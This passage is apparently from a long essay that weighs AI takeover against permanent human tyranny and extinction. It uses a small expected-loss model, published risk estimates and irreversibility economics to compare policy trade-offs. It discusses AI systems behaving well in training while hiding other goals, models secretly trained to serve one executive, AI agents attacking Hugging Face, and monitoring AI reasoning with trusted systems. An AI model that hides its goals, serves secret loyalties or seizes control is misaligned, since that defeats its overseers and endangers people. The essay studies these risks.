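On the other side, Davidson expects future AI systems to learn increasingly from automated tasks that reward productivity and success, with a smaller share of training devoted to kindness and honesty. Such a system might use much of the future for things that people consider worthless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to this description than to his picture of kind assistants. Still, he ended up "honestly leaning towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad".

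### Whether good behaviour reveals good values

When people on the forum LessWrong discussed *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, the main objection was that nobody knows what an AI system values. A capable system would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns rewards and avoids penalties. Its trainers couldn't tell a kind system from one waiting for a chance to pursue other goals. Neural networks trained by trial and error have often learned goals that their trainers didn't intend.

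Much of Davidson's argument depends on how AI systems have behaved while people were in control. This is a serious problem because an AI system would no longer need to please anyone after a takeover. Davidson replied that developers could monitor AI systems' reasoning as well as their actions, and perhaps use trusted systems to check more capable ones. Another reader thought he was right if alignment is easy but wrong if it is hard, because in that case an AI that took over would probably have much worse values.

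Some readers also argued about which ruler would be more likely to kill everyone. One said that almost no competent person wants human extinction, and that most of what people want, once they have enough to live on, involves other people. A dictator who wants admirers, or even frightened subjects, has to keep them alive. Another replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this, and that Hitler, who needed other people's cooperation, might have killed more than 95% of humanity if machines could have replaced them. The first reader answered that even then the survivors would keep some chance of a better world, which extinction would end forever.

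That answer applies the argument from irreversibility to the choice between a takeover by an AI and one by a human. It gives some reason to prefer a human ruler, provided that a human ruler is more likely to leave survivors. But if the ruler had loyal AI soldiers and never died, the survivors' chance of a better world might be tiny.

Davidson compares how good the future would be under each ruler, not how easily people could remove that ruler. An AI takeover could be less bad on average than a human one and still be harder to undo. Greenblatt estimates that about a quarter of AI takeovers would cause human extinction, leaving nobody to reverse them.

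### Pandemics that kill everyone

The asymmetry between extinction and tyranny is greatest if an engineered pandemic kills all humans before anyone has built AI that can carry on without people. Such a pandemic would leave no rulers, no subjects and no AI civilisation.

Few pandemics would be that bad, however. The disease would have to reach submarine crews, Antarctic research stations and isolated peoples such as the Sentinelese, who drive visitors away from their island. If several thousand people survived in places with food and tools, they would have some chance of rebuilding. The argument from irreversibility therefore applies most strongly to pandemics designed to leave no survivors, or to several diseases released at once.

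In reply to MacAskill's 1% estimate, a participant named Jari raised the particularly worrying possibility of mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Scientists fear that immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and crops. Living on a remote island might offer little protection if the bacteria also got into the soil and the food supply.

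Jari's question is fair because the 1% depends partly on the risk from biology. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics this century at one in thirty. If all of those catastrophes killed everyone, and another technological species had an even chance of evolving afterwards, pandemics alone would create about a 1.7% chance that life from Earth never reaches the stars. MacAskill must therefore think that extinction by pandemic is less likely than one in thirty, or that another technological species has a better than even chance of evolving.

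### Another species as recovery

MacAskill's confidence in evolution is hard to check. Animals have existed for roughly 600 million years, and as far as anyone knows, only one species has built a technological civilisation. People could only ask the question on a planet where this had happened, so the fact that it happened here is weak evidence about how often it would happen again.

If another intelligent species evolved, some philosophers would say that this made up for much of the loss. Greaves argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity's replacement by another species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the successors have the intelligence and sentience that made humans special. A 2023 Salon article attacks longtermists and several related movements for thinking this way, objecting that they care whether humanity has suitable successors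 but don't ultimately care whether *Homo sapiens* survives.

An intelligent species that evolved after human extinction would replace some of what was lost, but it wouldn't benefit anyone who had died or continue any human culture, though it might dig up the remains. It might also take tens of millions of years to appear. If a tyranny that lasts 10,000 years is too long to count as recoverable in any useful sense, so is a gap thousands of times longer. Anyone who dismisses the wait because only the total value of the future matters should, by the same standard, be much less troubled by tyrannies that last for centuries.

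If the evolution of a later species would count as recovery, a good civilisation of sentient AI systems should count too, and it would come much sooner. Nobody knows whether AI systems are or will be sentient, which makes it even less certain how much an AI takeover would destroy.

How humans die out matters to someone who would accept a new civilisation as a successor to ours, a point that *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* also makes. A disease that killed only humans would leave apes, monkeys and many other intelligent animals from which such a civilisation might evolve. Mirror bacteria might kill many of those animals too, and a superintelligence that took the Earth apart would leave none.

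### What evidence could narrow the disagreement

Researchers could test whether AI systems show the kind of concern that Greenblatt describes. They could give agents tasks in which protecting bystanders means giving up a tiny share of the reward, then repeatedly increase the total reward. The results would support Greenblatt if agents kept giving up the same share, and the reader who talked about peaches if they stopped once the sum became large. The results might not carry over to a superintelligence, and agents might behave well only because they recognised the test.

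The extent of automation will be evidence of how much danger people would face during a takeover. As long as AI systems need people to run power stations, mines and chip factories, killing everyone would also destroy the AI systems. Once robots can do this work and build more robots, people will lose that protection.

People can improve the chances of recovering from a pandemic, as well as study them. Governments could maintain well-stocked shelters whose staff rotate in after quarantine, so that enough people would survive to rebuild after a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. This would make the catastrophe less irreversible without giving anyone much power over others.

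No experiment can settle whether living like protected pandas would count as having something left to recover. People who think humanity would lose everything that matters if it lost control can treat an AI takeover as equivalent to extinction, whatever the death toll. But they should then say the same about a permanent human dictatorship whose subjects have equally little control.

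## Weighing probability, severity and the chance of recovery

Being sure that extinction is worse than tyranny isn't enough to decide whether to support a treaty that makes extinction a little less likely and tyranny a little more likely. The decision also depends on how much the treaty changes each risk, how bad the tyranny would be and whether people would ever get rid of it. A small model helps to separate these factors.

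Let extinction cost 1, meaning all the value the future would otherwise have had. A concentration of power then needs four numbers:

- *p* is the chance that it happens.
- *q* is the chance that people never undo it.
- *L* is the share of the future's value that they lose if they never undo it.
- *t* is the share that they lose if they do.

The expected loss is *p* × (*qL* + (1 − *q*)*t*). People who rely on the argument from irreversibility in effect claim that the bracketed term is close to zero, because few tyrannies last (*q* is small) and those that end do little damage to the whole future (*t* is small).

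In an invented example, a safety measure cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point and raises the risk of concentrated power by three. A permanent tyranny would destroy 80% of the future's value (*L* = 0.8), and a temporary one so little that *t* is roughly zero. If one tyranny in ten would be permanent, the three extra points are as bad as 3 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24 points of extinction risk, and the measure is well worth taking. If half would be permanent, they are as bad as 1.2 points, and the measure isn't worth taking. The break-even value of *q*, the probability that a tyranny would be permanent, is about 0.42, so a critic of the measure doesn't have to show that a tyranny would probably be permanent.

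*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats AI catastrophes in a similar way, multiplying the chance of a catastrophe by the chance that the loss becomes permanent. It warns that a measure may mostly prevent disasters that people would have recovered from, so that a larger share of the remaining ones are permanent even though the total risk has fallen. The same is true of *q*. Suppose there is an 8% chance of temporary tyranny and a 2% chance of permanent tyranny. If strong courts reduce these to 2% and 1%, *q* rises from 0.2 to 0.33 even though the risk of permanent tyranny halves. Someone looking only at *q* would conclude that the courts had made things worse.

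The same paper argues that anyone who claims a loss would be permanent has to explain why there would be no realistic way to recover. That is easy for extinction, but many safety measures reduce the risk of AI takeover, which people might survive. If a measure cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point and, as Greenblatt guesses, only a quarter of takeovers kill everyone, it cuts the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point. If only extinction is counted, the break-even *q* drops to about 0.10.

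### Counting only people now alive

Setting *t* near zero makes sense only for someone who counts a very long future. Suppose instead that only people now alive count, and that they have about 40 years left on average. In an extinction they would lose all 40. A tyranny that took away 80% of the value of each year would cause 0.8 times that loss if it lasted for the rest of their lives, and 0.8 × 14/40 = 0.28 times that loss if it lasted 14 years, the median for the regimes that Geddes and colleagues studied.

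With these figures, the measure breaks even at a *q* of about 0.10, not 0.42. If the tyranny lasted 28 years, the median time a country stays undemocratic, the measure wouldn't be worth taking even if every tyranny were certain to end. The table shows how the highest acceptable *q* depends on the assumptions.

| Who counts | Value lost in each year of tyranny | Length of a temporary tyranny | Measure worth taking if *q* is below |
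|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a very long future | 80% | any ordinary length | 0.42 |
| People now alive | 80% | 14 years | 0.10 |
| People now alive | 80% | 28 years | never worth taking |
| People now alive | 40% | 14 years | 0.74 |
| People now alive | 20% | any length | always worth taking |

An 80% loss is extreme. Plenty of people in today's autocracies raise families, do work they like and would disagree that their lives had lost four fifths of their value. With a 20% loss, the measure passes for any value of *q*. So for people now alive, the severity of a tyranny matters a great deal and its permanence hardly at all, since a regime that outlives them by a year harms them as much as one that outlives them by a million. Someone who bases the case for AI safety on the present generation can still say that extinction is worse than nearly any tyranny, but the claim that tyranny is reversible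 adds little to their argument.

### Published estimates

Nobody knows the real values. The published figures are mostly personal judgements, and the people who gave them were answering different questions.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading people in the field, asked attendees to estimate the chance of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 published answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and experienced forecasters debated one another's estimates and still disagreed enormously about extinction from AI. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave one of the higher figures in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He expects people to lose their economic, political and cultural influence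 as machines replace them, and he thinks better alignment wouldn't prevent this.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | about 10% | his own judgement |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | median 25% | survey of 59 people |
| Forecasting tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | from about one in a million to 37% (5th to 95th percentile) | forecasts, leaving out seven people who said zero |
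| Greenblatt | Extinction, if misaligned AI takes over | about 25% | rough notes on possible causes of death |
| Duvenaud | Destruction of much of what humanity values by 2100 | 70–80% | his own judgement |
| Caplan | A totalitarian world government that arises within 1,000 years and lasts at least as long | 5% | what he called guesswork |
| Caplan | Lasting totalitarianism, if there is a single world government | 25% | the same |

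The figures in the upper rows can't go straight into the model as the risk of extinction. If the summit's 25% consisted entirely of AI takeovers, Greenblatt's estimate would imply about a 6% chance of extinction. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought this might not make the future bad. Some attendees may also have counted human tyranny in an estimate that others read as the danger from AI systems, since permanent rule by a few people would disempower nearly everyone else.

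There is much less evidence for estimating *p*. Hadshar calls the probability of extreme power concentration high enough to be very concerning, but doesn't put a number on it. Experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* placed power centralisation among the five AI risks with the most severe expected harms. However, they considered only the next five years, which is too short a period to show whether a concentration of power is permanent.

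Caplan's 25% is the closest thing to a published value of *q* when the concentrated power is a world government. If a treaty made such a government three percentage points more likely, his estimate implies that the risk of lasting totalitarianism would rise by 0.75 points. At *L* = 0.8, that is as bad as adding 0.6 points of extinction risk, so the treaty would be worthwhile if it also cut extinction risk by one point. If advanced AI doubled Caplan's 25%, which nobody can rule out, the added harm would equal 1.2 points of extinction risk and the same treaty would do more harm than good.

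The decision also depends on how much an action would change the risk, but these estimates all give only its level. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 2% and thinks a particular treaty would halve it has more reason to sign than someone who puts it at 30% and thinks the treaty would barely affect it.

### How bad permanent rule by a few would be

The value of *L* is at least as controversial as the probabilities. Some people put it above 1, meaning they would prefer extinction. In one online argument about pausing AI, a participant said that a stagnant totalitarian state would be worse than human extinction, and that people who push for totalitarianism have never lived under it. Another responded that people who recommend extinction haven't experienced that either. A third said that their own parents had lived under totalitarianism, and that they supported a pause partly to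 reduce the risk of it.

The preference for extinction is easiest to defend for people who give priority to preventing suffering. To them, an empty world contains nothing bad, while a permanent dystopia might contain more suffering than all of history so far. If *L* is 2, the break-even *q* in the original example falls to 0.17, and if *L* is 10, it falls to 0.03, at which point irreversibility is a reason to fear tyranny more than extinction.

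At the other extreme, some people think the subjects of an all-powerful elite might live very well. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* describes a future in which the United States and China have a monopoly on superintelligence. Production would become so cheap that giving everyone else a very good life would take a tiny share of the rulers' resources, so a few rulers with a slight wish to help would be enough. More ruthless rulers couldn't easily get rid of them, because each ruler would control weapons that nobody could defend against. The post compares this with North Korea, whose nuclear weapons deter a far stronger United States.

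A reader objected that many people have an urge to dominate others that is often stronger than their altruism. The reader also thought North Korea was an odd model, since its people have no way to threaten their government. In the reader's view, ordinary people gained political influence when firearms let a peasant kill a knight, and any comfort they enjoy will be short-lived once they lose the power to protect it.

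The historical claim is weaker than the reader suggests, because European peasants could get guns for centuries before most of them could vote. But the objection doesn't depend on it. If the rulers can stop the welfare payments whenever they like, everyone's standard of living depends on the whims of the rulers and their successors for as long as the regime lasts.

Hadshar gives two more reasons why things might turn out tolerably. Rulers who can't lose power have less reason to censor or torture anyone, and someone might take power reluctantly, to stop a race to build unsafe AI. Davidson similarly argues that many people are cruel because it gets them something, so a ruler who already has everything may behave better. Neither writer relies on this, and some cruelty comes from spite or fanaticism, which would remain even if the ruler were secure.

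Hadshar also argues that a benevolent dictatorship could still waste much of the future's potential, because fewer people's values would shape it and nobody might be able to correct the rulers' moral mistakes. She asks readers to imagine the Romans' moral blind spots as permanent policy. For example, a well-meaning Roman emperor with loyal AI might have fed everybody but kept slavery forever.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what to count. Someone who judges a regime by how comfortable its people are might put *L* at 0.1, and the measure in the example would then be worth taking even if every tyranny were permanent. Another person could put *L* close to 1 for the same regime by counting what free people might eventually have achieved.

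When *t* is near zero, only the product of *q* and *L* matters. A mild tyranny that never ends (*q* = 1, *L* = 0.1) counts the same as one that ruins everything but has only a 10% chance of lasting (*q* = 0.1, *L* = 1). But *q* and *L* probably aren't independent. A comfortable population has less reason to revolt, so the mildest regimes may be the hardest to end. If so, multiplying an average *q* by an average *L* somewhat overstates the danger.

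### The value of keeping options open

Economists have studied irreversible choices since the 1970s, and their main result seems at first to favour a halt. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) considers a piece of wild land that developers want to build on. Nobody yet knows how much the land will be worth if left alone, and nobody can restore it once it has been built on.

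Suppose building on the land is worth 10 now and 9 a few years later. If the land is left wild, it has an even chance of being worth 18 or nothing, which is 9 on average. Someone who compared the averages would build now. But someone who waited would learn the land's value, then keep it wild if it was worth 18 and build if it was worth nothing. Waiting is therefore worth (18 + 9) / 2 = 13.5 on average. Waiting without learning anything is worth only 9, so the information adds 4.5. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying a decision to commit to some irreversible action.

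In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, published the same year, the French economist Claude Henry (1974) examined plans for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks.

If building superintelligence is like clearing the forest, halting its development is like leaving the forest standing for now. Governments can end a halt later, and by then researchers may know whether they can align such a system. A halt would also delay the benefits of AI.

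But in Arrow and Fisher's case, the information arrives whether or not anybody builds. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". Dean Ball rejects this assumption for AI, saying that nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building large parts of one. If he is right, a halt is like waiting without learning, which is worth 9 when building now is worth 10. The halt that Scher and colleagues propose would allow some learning, since people could still study existing models but not stronger ones.

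According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but it also fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. Someone with a fatal illness that AI might help to cure is in roughly that position, because a cure that arrives in twenty years can't make up for not having one now.

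Precautions can be irreversible as well. The OECD mentions spending on equipment that has only one use, such as fishing boats. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) recommends that regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. But he warns that a problem sometimes has irreversible harms on every side, and that regulation may cause some of them. Critics of a halt think that this is such a case. Keeping the option to stop superintelligence requires little sacrifice if people can later dismantle the agency that stops it, but might require a very large one if they can't.

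*Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) also distinguishes two senses of the word, a loss of flexibility and the loss of something unique and irreplaceable. Extinction is irreversible in both senses. A permanent tyranny is a harder case because the ruler keeps the flexibility that everyone else has lost and could choose to free them. Calling such a regime reversible because the ruler might relent would mistake one person's options for humanity's.

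### Making safety measures easier to undo

Arrow and Fisher's reasoning supports giving up some of a safety measure's benefit to keep it reversible. In the original example with *q* = 0.5, the added risk of tyranny counted for 1.2 points, more than the 1-point cut in extinction risk. Suppose a new clause makes the measure's powers lapse unless several legislatures renew them, and this brings *q* down to 0.3. The clause also makes it more likely that the powers lapse too early, so the measure now cuts extinction risk by 0.8 points instead of 1. The added risk of tyranny now counts for only 0.72 points, so the weaker measure is worth taking.

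MacAskill and Assadi recommend such reauthorisation clauses for major treaties. They also recommend postponing other irreversible decisions, such as how to allocate resources in space. Legislatures often renew temporary powers out of habit, which gives some reason to doubt the clauses. A clause would also be useless against a regime that had stopped obeying its legislature.

Lifting a halt on dangerous AI training may be the irreversible step. If the halt lapses by accident and a company builds an uncontrollable system, no later vote can fix that, whereas keeping the halt a year too long loses people a year of benefits. This suggests that the ban on dangerous training should continue unless governments vote to end it, while powers to search, monitor and punish should end unless governments vote to keep them. The two can't be fully separated, because a ban that nobody may enforce won't last,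 but a government could let its powers over individual researchers lapse and still count the chips in large data centres.

### Neglect and tractability

Deciding whether to accept a trade-off is different from deciding what to work on. For someone choosing a career or allocating a grant, it also matters how many people already work on each problem and how much one more person could achieve.

MacAskill guesses that effective altruists and people in AI safety put 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour into AI safety as into preventing AI-enabled concentration of human power. Hadshar knew of only a few dozen people working on preventing such concentration. In September 2025 she could find only one public grant programme for this work, worth $4 million.

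Suppose that the chance of extinction is 5%, and that concentrated power has *p* = 5%, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = 0.8. The expected loss from concentrated power is then 0.4%, which is 12.5 times smaller than the expected loss from extinction. Suppose also that doubling the number of people working on a problem halves the good that one more person can do. If 30 times as many people work on preventing extinction, the next worker does 2.4 times as much good on concentrated power. If only ten times as many do, the next worker still does more good by working to prevent extinction. So a person can think extinction is the far greater danger and still reasonably work on concentrated power.

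This helps explain why the 16 people MacAskill surveyed, a tiny and probably unrepresentative sample, ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power ahead of misaligned AI when he asked where they would put one more capable person. AI's effects on how societies reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after AGI.

The larger survey of 59 people had a similar result. In it, 43 wanted the field to spend more or much more effort on the danger of humans using AI to take over. On average, respondents very slightly favoured less effort on AI takeover, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032.

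A critic said that the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views, and had then included memos in the reading list that called for more attention to human takeover. An organiser replied that attendees had voted those memos up, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. The critic also found the question ambiguous. Some people may have thought they were dividing a fixed budget, and others that they could ask for more of everything. Both surveys are evidence of what one influential group thinks, but that group isn't representative of AI researchers or the public.

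Neglect can also mean that a problem is hard. Hadshar says nobody yet knows what works against AI-enabled power concentration, because so few people have tried anything. She advises most people to keep the danger in mind for now rather than work on it directly, because clumsy efforts could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or convince rivals to seize it before somebody else does.

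### Measures that lower both risks

A measure that lowers both risks is worth having at any value of *q*. Suppose a modest measure cuts the risk of extinction by 0.3 points and the risk of concentrated power by 0.5. With *L* = 0.8 and *t* near zero, it does more good than the original measure, which cuts the first risk by one point but raises the second by three, whenever *q* is above 0.25.

Hutchinson's two examples are a pause in AI development and good protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. A ban on only superintelligence might come too late to prevent concentrated power, since AI that merely matched people at most jobs could already replace the workers and soldiers rulers now need. To prevent that, governments would have to stop development earlier and give up more of its benefits. A pause also counts as an example only if its enforcers give up their powers afterwards.

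Governments can protect whistleblowers without large new powers. An employee might report that a company is ignoring signs of misalignment, or that an executive has had a model trained to secretly serve him. Existing law covers the first case better. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which it defines mainly by deaths, injuries and property damage. An employee who discovered a model's hidden loyalty before it had hurt anyone might have trouble showing that it qualified. Legislators could fix this by explicitly including hidden loyalties in the law.

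Hadshar also lists better security inside AI companies, which would make it harder for an insider to tamper with a model's training, and AI systems that refuse to break the law for anyone. Law-following systems would hinder a coup and many crimes that a misaligned system might commit, but they would give much less protection against a ruler who could change the law first.

Sharing access to the most capable AI is more contentious. Hadshar wants developers to share it widely where that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies such as Congress and auditors, so that nobody gains an overwhelming lead. The forum post about offence-dominant weapons argues against spreading the technology, because some weapons that AI could help design would be cheap to build and nearly impossible to stop. For example, launching two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several. On this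 view, governments should control the technology early, even if this concentrates power.

Hadshar accepts that concentration could reduce some dangers. A developer without rivals would have less reason to neglect safety, and a world with one dominant power would have no great-power war. But the struggle to become that power might make everyone more reckless. She thinks it is unclear whether concentrated power would increase or reduce the other dangers from AI overall, and she denies that the only options are a benevolent dictatorship and catastrophe. Her alternative combines regulation, international coordination, better alignment and AI tools that help people reason. If the forum post is right that a single undefendable weapon is enough, that combination would have to stop every attempt to build one. Sharing access only with auditors and legislatures would at least limit how many people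 could try.
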